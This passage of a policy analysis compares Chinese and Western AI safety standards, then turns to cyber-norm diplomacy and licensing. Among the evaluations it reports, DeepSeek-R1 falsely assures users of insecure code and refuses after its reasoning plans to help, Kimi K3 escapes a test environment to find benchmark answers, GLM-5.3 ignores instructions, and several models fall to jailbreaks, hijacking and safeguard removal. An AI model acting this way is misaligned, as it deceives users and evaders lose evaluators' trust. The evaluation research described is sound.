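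The two rules also reflect different ideas of what is wrong with a weapon recipe. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had put hazardous chemicals in the "content security" category of its safety benchmark, alongside gambling and pornography. CAICT later renamed the category "red lines". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead focused on how much a model helped someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet.

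Testing for prohibited content and testing for added help can lead assessors to reject different answers. An assessor who looks for prohibited content might reject a history of nerve gas that any library could supply, but pass a series of answers about temperatures and glassware that never mention a weapon yet help someone through the hardest steps of making one. An assessor who measures how much help an answer adds to what is already available would pass the history and reject the series.

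Zhang and colleagues see the numerical limits in China's standard as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. That seems too generous, since the 90% rule does not measure a capability. But the rule does show that Chinese regulators will set a number and make companies test against it, which Western governments have mostly avoided doing.

Pass rates also have advantages. An official can check one quickly and apply the same number to every company. The result of testing against a capability threshold depends on how hard the testers try, and a lazy tester will find that a dangerous model is safe. Once a model has crossed a threshold, regulators would also need something like a pass rate to learn how often its safeguards fail. The acceptable failure rate would have to be far lower than one in ten, and regulators would have to measure it against people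 trying to get past the safeguards.

### What systematic comparisons have found

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of Chinese and American texts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by type of risk and method of governance. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

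Chinese and American texts overlapped strongly on only two risks, poor reliability and users not knowing enough about the system they are dealing with. Overlap was rated moderate for dangerous capabilities, which included weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-replication, though agreement on weapons was quite strong. Some Chinese texts mentioned models that evade human control, but American ones discussed the subject far more. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

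These results are a problem for a standard limited to catastrophic risks, because the two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended limiting talks on technical standards to commercial product safety and leaving out national security. They wanted the two governments to discuss dangerous capabilities separately, and thought the governments might reach an initial consensus on what to test and where to draw red lines.

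The study also found moderate overlap on licensing and registration. The American evidence for this came largely from Biden's order, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump has since revoked the order. Most of the American evidence is similarly dated, since 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch under Biden or earlier. The Chinese evidence predates all three versions of TC260's framework, so it probably understates China's current interest in weapons and loss of control.

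The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes them, and quotes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which both countries recognised risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control". Such statements show that officials can agree on wording, which is much easier than agreeing on a test for these risks.

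In a newer study, updated for a conference in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared China's main AI rules and guidance with the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but did not code passages. They found the same catastrophic risks in TC260's framework as in Western laws and company policies, and concluded that governments are converging on policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. They recommend that China make such policies mandatory, so they had some reason to emphasise the similarities. They acknowledge that China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems.

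One paper defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and describes this threshold as consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan. If this is right, the two countries already use similar numbers for a catastrophe, even though China adopted its numbers with floods and earthquakes in mind. This may be the paper's most useful finding for negotiators.

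Practice lags behind the documents. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. Several Western companies had also broken the promise, and eight of the 20 signatories in total had published no framework. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results.

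## Can a model's catastrophic safety be tested apart from its political content controls?

Evaluators can test for most catastrophic risks without scoring a model's politics. For example, they can check whether a program the model wrote can break into a server, regardless of how the model describes Taiwan. But developers use the same methods to stop a model from answering questions about Tibet and about nerve agents, and training a model to follow political restrictions may also affect its performance on unrelated tasks. American evaluators have sometimes scored Chinese models on both hacking and politics in the same report.

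### The same tools for both jobs

A developer can remove a subject from the training data, train the model to refuse questions about it, or screen users' prompts and the model's answers. These methods work for any subject. A Chinese company can use a classifier to strip calls for subversion from its data, and could strip out virology papers the same way. Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests, whether about the Tiananmen protests or anthrax. Anthropic's classifiers screen out help with weapons, and a Chinese keyword library can screen out political slogans.

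An evaluator therefore learns little from the fact that a model has a filter. The evaluator has to ask the model questions to find out what the filter blocks, and can choose questions that leave politics out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, has a private test of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each request has a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past a company's defences. The test does not measure a model's view of the Communist Party.

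The choice of method matters more for open models, because users can run them without the developer's screening. Users can also remove a model's refusals with techniques such as abliteration, which edits the part of the model that produces them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimated that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars. Knowledge missing from a model is probably harder to restore, because someone has to find the material and train the model on it.

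### When political words change ordinary code

The best-known evidence that political controls affect other work comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code in prompts that included politically sensitive words unrelated to the task. The researchers ran the published model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app.

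The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second AI model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also rated 85 of the answers, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

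R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description of the customer. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1's reasoning, which users can read because the model is open, often contained a detailed plan for the task, but R1 then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal must have come from the model itself, not an external filter.

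In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and a page for administrators, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

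The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each customer description produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent, a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance in about one comparison in 35, and CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons. The figure also reflects two changes to the prompt, because the baseline mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. The refusals and the website test are harder to attribute to chance.

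CrowdStrike did not know why R1 behaved like this, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It tentatively suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Party line might have taught it to associate the Uyghurs with something bad, and that association might then have affected its code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which CrowdStrike cites for this idea, found an effect in the opposite direction. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This result makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible but does not test it.

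R1 may instead have learned the associations from ordinary web pages, many of which mention Tibet and the Uyghurs in connection with conflict, in which case censorship training played no part. Or it may have learned to be reluctant about these subjects and sometimes done careless work instead of refusing. Rates for the same trigger words in Western models would help decide between these explanations, but CrowdStrike published only those models' baseline rates. The best experiment would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had received political training, but CrowdStrike had only the finished model.

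The study also found a problem with honesty. In one case R1 assured the user that its payment code followed "PayPal's best practices", although the code had several severe flaws and some of it would not run. A false assurance like this should worry evaluators in any country. The "kill switch" is also a problem for evaluators who read a model's reasoning to predict what it will do, because R1 refused requests after its reasoning contained a plan to help. Refusing to write a website is harmless, but the same mismatch would be dangerous if harmless-looking reasoning preceded a harmful action.

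These effects can spread from one model to another. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. The effects may not be limited to Chinese models. CrowdStrike suspected that other models might have their own trigger words, and *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's study alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Evaluators who test Chinese models for political side effects should also test American ones, using words that are sensitive in the United States.

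### A heavily censored model with little protection against misuse

CAISI's evaluations are better evidence that a model can restrict political content and still comply with criminal requests. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents that ran on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

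R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models and the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by that December. DeepSeek had evidently put a lot of work into controlling what the model said about politics, but this gave it very little protection against criminals using a well-known jailbreak.

The 94% figure is compatible with the 90% pass rate that Chinese companies must reach, because the Chinese standard does not require assessors to use jailbreaks.

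CAISI's early reports also evaluated models' political content. The DeepSeek report found that the company's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, when asked about sensitive subjects, agreed with an average of about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and a still lower share in Spanish and Arabic. The Kimi report gave the model's scores for hacking ability but did not test whether it would help a criminal.

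| CAISI report | Model | Hacking ability | Protection against misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Tested | Tested; weak against a common jailbreak | Scored |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested | Not tested | Scored |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Tested | Tested; mixed results | Not scored |
| July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Kimi K3 | Tested | Safeguards did not stop hacking tasks | Not scored |

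CAISI's political scoring is nearly the opposite of the Chinese standard. A Chinese assessor can fail a model for contradicting the Party on Taiwan, while CAISI gave a model a worse score for agreeing with the Party, so no single answer could satisfy both. Kimi K2 Thinking came closer to satisfying both than most models did, but it did so by answering differently in different languages, which is little evidence of honesty.

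There is a case for scoring models on their political content, since a company that uses one to summarise the news has good reason to check whether it repeats a government's propaganda. But such a score measures accuracy and influence, and a model could repeat every one of the Party's talking points without helping anyone make a weapon.

Chinese developers would also find it hard to accept CAISI as a referee because of its instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". CAISI says its tasks include working to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates". This gives Chinese companies a reason to dismiss the 94% figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

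Members of Congress still treat politics and hacking as one problem. In the foreword to their November 2026 report, the two House committees warned that Chinese models bring their developers' priorities and assumptions into American companies, and that Chinese developers are making powerful hacking abilities freely available.

### Newer models and outside evaluators

CAISI did not score political narratives in either of its July 2026 reports, so it can evidently leave them out. Its results for GLM-5.2 were more favourable than those for DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones.

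GLM-5.2 did much worse when requests expressed no malicious intent. CAISI gave it ten agentic tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. The model had apparently learned to recognise requests that sound criminal, roughly as a keyword filter does, so a careful attacker could avoid refusals by wording requests differently.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any screening Z.ai may add to its service, but tested the American models with their public safeguards on. It acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. A Chinese developer could fairly call the comparison uneven, but an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and run it exactly as CAISI did, which isn't possible with a closed American model.

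Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so caution does not explain its lower score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) may explain it.

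Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It published the model's hacking scores and spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

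Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison deserves some caution because Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But they also noted that CAISI had found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for hacking.

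Evaluators outside both companies found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

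### Moonshot removes hacking from the training data

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a different precaution on Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the fullest account, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

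Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It had three attempts at each task.

Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks it could not solve. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cut prevented only about a sixth of the increase between the two models. The released model was still good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

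A likely reason for the modest effect is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read a large program and notice a mistake in it already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. By contrast, a model that has never read about the Tiananmen killings can't work out from general knowledge that they happened. Removing data therefore probably works better for censoring history than for preventing cyberattacks. Biology may lie somewhere in between, since making a pathogen takes specific knowledge as well as general skill.

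AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the most sophisticated hacking ability. It did not set a fixed limit on that ability. The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. Moonshot gave DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash a score of 85.7% on the same test, so the removal took K3.1 Pro from above its main Chinese rival to just below it.

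A relative limit like this one rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Under a common standard, a capability threshold would have to stay fixed, or at least change only when the parties agreed.

Moonshot may have had other reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August, when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Still, a Chinese developer measured a catastrophic risk, acted on it and published the result, none of which the filing rules required. It also compared the model with and without one part of its training, which nobody outside DeepSeek could do for DeepSeek-R1. If Moonshot or DeepSeek did the same for political training, they could show whether that training makes a model's code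 less secure.

### Which tests can leave politics out

Tests of hacking ability are the easiest to keep neutral, because a computer can score them. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI uses, tests a model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model earns points for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Chinese and American assessors who ran the same model under the same conditions should get nearly the same score. UK AISI also tests models on narrower hacking skills at four levels of difficulty. Tests of whether an attacker can hijack an agent are nearly as neutral, since the Chinese and American governments would both count stolen passwords as a failure.

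Assessors can't let a model build a pathogen to see whether the pathogen works, so tests for biological weapons depend more on expert judgement. Experts would have to decide which steps are hard and how much an answer helps. Their governments may not want to share the details, and the experts may disagree, but their disagreements would not be about ideology.

Refusal tests are neutral only if China and the United States both accept the questions. Both sides would easily agree that a model should refuse to help attack a hospital's computers. But if a user in Beijing asks for software to get around China's internet censorship, a Chinese assessor would probably want the model to refuse, while an American one might consider refusal a failure. A shared test would have to leave such questions out, but it would lose little because none of them involves mass harm.

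Tests for deception are harder to separate from politics. Evaluators worried about loss of control want to know whether a model hides information it has, and a censored model does this when asked about Tiananmen. If the test included this question, a model could fail it by complying with Chinese rules. Evaluators could instead ask the model about its own conduct, such as whether it changed a file or cheated on a task. That would keep politics out of the questions, but a model that has learned to conceal some facts might be more likely to conceal others.

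Some tests can't be neutral. An assessor must decide which political answers are right before scoring a model's agreement with Party narratives, "socialist core values" or the American order's "ideological neutrality". Tests for manipulation have a similar problem.

A neutral test may still need politically sensitive words in its prompts. If CrowdStrike is right, an evaluator who asks only for a football club's website will miss flaws that appear when the customer is Tibetan. The evaluator could give a model the same coding task for both customers and grade only the security of the code. A Chinese developer might dislike the choice of customers, but its model would not lose points for anything it wrote about Tibet.

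## How did rival states handle the same disagreement over cybersecurity?

Governments have already had a version of this argument about computer networks. Russia and China speak of "information security", which includes protection from harmful content, while Western states speak of "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks and data. The two sides still agreed on voluntary rules for states in 2015 and on a cybercrime treaty in 2024, largely by leaving out political content, though some of it has since come back.

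### Two terms for two subjects

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group then made up of China, Russia and four Central Asian states, set out its view in June 2009 in its *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. The agreement defines information security as protecting "individuals, society and the state" from "destructive and other negative impacts in the information space". This definition could cover protection from newspaper articles as well as from computer viruses.

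The agreement lists six main threats. Information warfare, terrorism, cybercrime and infrastructure failures could all appear in a Western document, though the agreement defines information warfare to include "psychologically manipulating masses of the population". Another threat is information that harms a state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex gives examples, such as promoting separatism, inciting ethnic strife and "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state". China's 2025 standard for generative AI begins its list of 31 risks with very similar items.

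The last threat is the use of a "dominant position in the information space" to hold other countries back. TC260 made much the same complaint about export controls in 2026. China therefore treated both political content and technological dependence as security problems long before it regulated chatbots.

In September 2011, four of the group's members, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, took these ideas to the United Nations. Their *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) proposed a voluntary code of conduct. States that joined would help to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined "other countries' political, economic and social stability". The code promised freedom to seek and share information, but only "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations",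 so a government could remove the freedom by passing a law.

The code also banned "hostile activities" and the spread of "information weapons" without defining either. Meyer (2015), a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, pointed out in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* that a state might consider it hostile to host an opposition group's website, and wondered whether selling subscriptions to a critical publication would count as spreading information weapons. The United States and many other Western countries largely dismissed the code as an attempt to justify state control of the internet, according to Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*.

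Six states submitted a revised code in January 2015. They replaced the ban on information weapons with a promise to avoid "activities which run counter to the task of maintaining international peace and security". They also dropped the reference to national laws and cited the main international treaty on civil and political rights instead. But *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) found that the new text emphasised the treaty's grounds for restricting free expression and did not mention privacy. The sponsors also kept their language about undermining stability. They had moved towards Western vocabulary without changing their position much. The UN never adopted either version.

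### How the expert groups kept content out

Small groups of government experts, which could issue a report only if every member agreed, made more progress. According to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the first group met in 2004 and considered whether to discuss content or only infrastructure, but ended without a consensus report. The groups that did reach consensus wrote mainly about infrastructure.

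Experts from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). This had been a key aim of the United States and its allies. The experts also agreed that state sovereignty applies to ICT infrastructure on a country's territory, which mattered more to China and Russia, and that security must go hand in hand with human rights. Each side could therefore point to a sentence it wanted, but, as Meyer observed, the experts had not settled how far a state's sovereignty over the internet extends.

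Two years later, a group of 20 states went further. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or harm its computer emergency response teams. It should also take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure and respect human rights online, including freedom of expression. The General Assembly unanimously called on all members to be guided by the report.

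The experts avoided the dispute over content in several ways. They wrote about "ICTs" and defined neither "information security" nor "cybersecurity". In both 2013 and 2015 they "noted" the code of conduct, acknowledging that it existed without endorsing it. In 2015 they also recommended that future talks avoid duplicating the work of other forums on crime, human rights and internet governance. Governments that cared about those subjects could therefore agree to a report and still pursue them elsewhere.

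The reports still covered some content. The 2013 report describes terrorists using ICTs to recruit and to promote their ideas, and the 2015 report mentions incitement. No government in the talks wanted to defend terrorist recruitment, so they had little to argue about.

States can selectively quote even an agreement this careful. Grigsby noted that the sponsors of the 2015 code borrowed the experts' line that "additional norms could be developed over time" but left out their conclusion that existing international law applies. Western governments had treated that conclusion as the main achievement of the 2013 report.

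### Why the 2017 round failed

The next group, of 25 states, failed in June 2017 over something other than content. According to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a paper from the European Society of International Law, the talks broke down over paragraph 34 of the draft report. It dealt with three legal questions:

- countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law
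- the right of self-defence
- international humanitarian law, which limits how states fight wars

The United States wanted the report to say clearly that all three applied to cyber operations. Cuba objected, and Russia and China reportedly did too. According to a report carried by BIIA, a trade association, the Cuban representative argued that recognising self-defence would militarise cyberspace and legitimise sanctions, or even military action, by states claiming to be victims of hacking. Weaker states also had a practical reason to worry because, as The Cipher Brief explained, countries with strong cyber forces could use a right of self-defence, while others would have little to respond with.

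The American delegate, Markoff, rejected the objections. In *Explanation of Position*, Markoff (2017) concluded that the objecting governments believed they were "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends". Markoff also argued that a report on settling disputes peacefully would deter nobody if it left out the lawful ways to respond to an attack.

People still disagree about how close the group came to agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) describes two accounts. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text until Cuba refused at the last moment. In the other, the two sides were too far apart for the talks ever to succeed. Either way, states that had agreed in 2015 on limits to government conduct could not agree in 2017 on how victims may respond to violations. The same problem could arise with an AI licence if one state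 accused another's developer of a breach and wanted to cut off its chip supply.

### What states recovered after 2017

The General Assembly responded to the failure in 2018 by creating both another expert group, which the United States favoured, and an "open-ended working group" that any UN member could join, which Russia favoured. Both groups produced consensus reports in 2021. The experts recovered one of the three points lost in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, they recognised that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations, though only in armed conflict.

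The working group used a different method to keep content out of its consensus report. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared that report with the chair's own summary of the talks. States had debated disinformation and election interference at some length, but in the consensus report these threats became general statements or purely technical matters. The chair's summary, which did not need everyone's agreement, recorded more of the debate, so governments could put a concern on record without making the others accept it.

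By then, Russia and its partners were not the only states worried about disinformation. In the next working group, which ran from 2021 to 2025, Switzerland raised it, as did Russia, Iran and Pakistan. Non-Western states also sometimes wanted a narrow agenda. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several countries wanted to discuss how language models might help criminals or spread false information. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, China and Russia were among the states that objected, arguing that this went beyond the group's mandate and into the work of other UN bodies.

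In July 2025, the working group agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The group's final report left possible new norms and binding obligations to later talks and did not mention humanitarian law. The forum's founding documents also include political content. Digital Watch noted that the resolutions that created the two working groups touch on propaganda, and that some states cite those resolutions in negotiations alongside the experts' reports.

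Much of the argument has now moved to procedure. At the first meeting, in March 2026, Russia, supported by China, Iran and others, insisted that all states approve the leaders of the forum's thematic groups. The EU and many developing countries were content to let the chair choose them. Several Western states suggested that the groups start with ransomware and critical infrastructure, but Iran and Russia wanted every topic to need consensus. The first thematic groups are due to meet from December 7 to 11, 2026. A state that lost an argument over the scope of an AI standard could likewise try to reopen it by contesting who sets the agenda of the body that runs the standard.

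### The cybercrime convention

The experts had left cybercrime, among other subjects, to other forums. The main treaty on cybercrime was the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia never joined. In December 2019, Russia persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a UN treaty. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, and the United States and the EU voted against.

Russia's 2021 draft treaty would have criminalised several kinds of speech, including inciting "subversive or armed activities", justifying genocide or Nazi crimes, and distributing extremist material, which covered calls for illegal acts motivated by political or ideological hatred. During the talks, China proposed an offence of spreading false information. Western governments opposed these proposals, and the final treaty includes none of them.

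The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on December 24, 2024. It requires members to criminalise 11 kinds of conduct. Seven involve attacking computers or using them for forgery, theft and fraud, and one is laundering the proceeds. The other three concern content or communication: child sexual abuse material, grooming a child for a sexual offence, and sharing intimate images without consent. Governments kept content in the treaty where they agreed it was harmful, as with terrorist recruitment in the experts' reports. They still allowed some national differences, such as letting a country limit the offence on child abuse material to images of real people.

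The treaty's rules on sharing evidence cover many more crimes than its list of offences. A government can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country sets its own sentences. Inciting subversion of state power qualifies in China, where it carries up to five years, and more for ringleaders. Negotiators had kept subversion out of the chapter on crimes, but a prosecutor could still use the chapter on cooperation to ask a foreign government for a dissident's emails.

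Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, have made this objection. They warn that governments could use the treaty against journalists, critics and gay people in countries that punish them severely. They also fear that requests will stay secret, so the person concerned can never challenge them.

The treaty's defenders reply that no country has to help with a political prosecution. A state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. Article 6 also states that nothing in the treaty permits suppressing human rights, including free expression. In August 2024, Iran called a vote to delete that sentence and lost 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. Supporters also stress that many developing countries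 are outside the Budapest Convention and need a reliable way to get evidence about fraud and child abuse from abroad.

These safeguards should work fairly well when the country receiving the request wants to refuse. A German court, for example, is unlikely to hand over a Chinese dissident's messages. The safeguards do little when both governments want to punish a critic, but two such governments could cooperate without a treaty. The hardest cases are probably in between, where the receiving government does not want to punish the critic but has weak courts or depends on the country making the request.

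The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and the EU were among the 72 signatories there, but the United States did not sign. States can sign the convention until the end of 2026, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

The list of offences may also grow. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it told the negotiating committee to meet again two years later to work on a protocol that could add more crimes. Russia accepted a short list knowing it would have another chance to lengthen it. A narrow AI agreement could widen in either of these ways. For example, if members had to share information about any "serious AI incident" and each defined the term in its own law, a chatbot's political answers could come under the agreement without any change to its list of risks.

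### Norms, crimes and licences

Neither agreement required a state to rely on another state's technical judgement. The 2015 norms are voluntary and address governments, so no inspector checks whether a country has met them. States may have found the norms easy to accept because nobody could check compliance. The cybercrime convention is binding, but prosecutors and courts apply it one case at a time. An AI licence would be harder to agree on, because a government would have to trust a rival's test results before letting in a product. The cyber talks therefore suggest how rivals limit the subject of an agreement, but they offer little evidence about whether rivals would accept each other's certificates.

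Aviation is a better precedent for certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards for aircraft and crews, among other things. China, Russia and the United States are all members. Each country certifies its own aircraft and pilots, and the others must recognise its certificates if its requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum.

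A country that can't or won't follow a standard can stay in the system. Article 38 requires it to notify the organisation of the difference, and the organisation tells the other members. An aircraft that falls short of a standard can fly to another country only with that country's permission. The other members therefore know about the disagreement and have a measured response to it, which the cyber experts could not agree on in 2017.

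This is easier in aviation than it would be for AI, because governments have no ideological disagreement about basic aircraft safety. A country can also refuse to let an aircraft land, whereas people can download an open model from anywhere.

The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, which its members cared about a great deal. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The next year, the members unanimously adopted an amendment that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but they did not try to regulate air forces in general.

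## Could American, European and Chinese developers be licensed under a standard covering only catastrophic risk?

American, European and Chinese developers could probably be licensed under one standard if it covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and if each government tested its own companies. The governments would have to agree on tests, some of which do not exist yet, but not on what safety means in general. Most of the rules would also be harder to meet for a company that publishes its models than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

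### A shared minimum with national additions

Under a standard covering only catastrophic risk, every participating state would hold its developers to the same minimum requirements before they built or released a highly capable model. Each state could then add rules for its own market, which other states would not have to enforce. China could keep its filing system and its list of 31 risks, the EU could keep requiring companies to assess manipulation, and the US government could keep refusing to buy "woke" models.

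The licence would therefore certify that a developer had met the minimum standard for catastrophic risk, but it would not give permission to sell. Chinese regulators would accept that a licensed Californian company had met that standard, but they could still keep its chatbot out of China because of what it wrote about Taiwan. A licensed Chinese company would still have to satisfy European law on manipulation before selling a model in Europe.

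Some states could also set stricter rules on catastrophic risk itself than the common standard requires. Trager and colleagues suggested that one set of standards might apply worldwide while a group of allied states enforced stricter ones among themselves.

### Agreement without shared values

In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1989) argued that people who disagree about morality and religion may still accept the same political idea of justice and support the same institutions. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Each group supports the shared idea for reasons that come from its own beliefs, so no group has to convert another.

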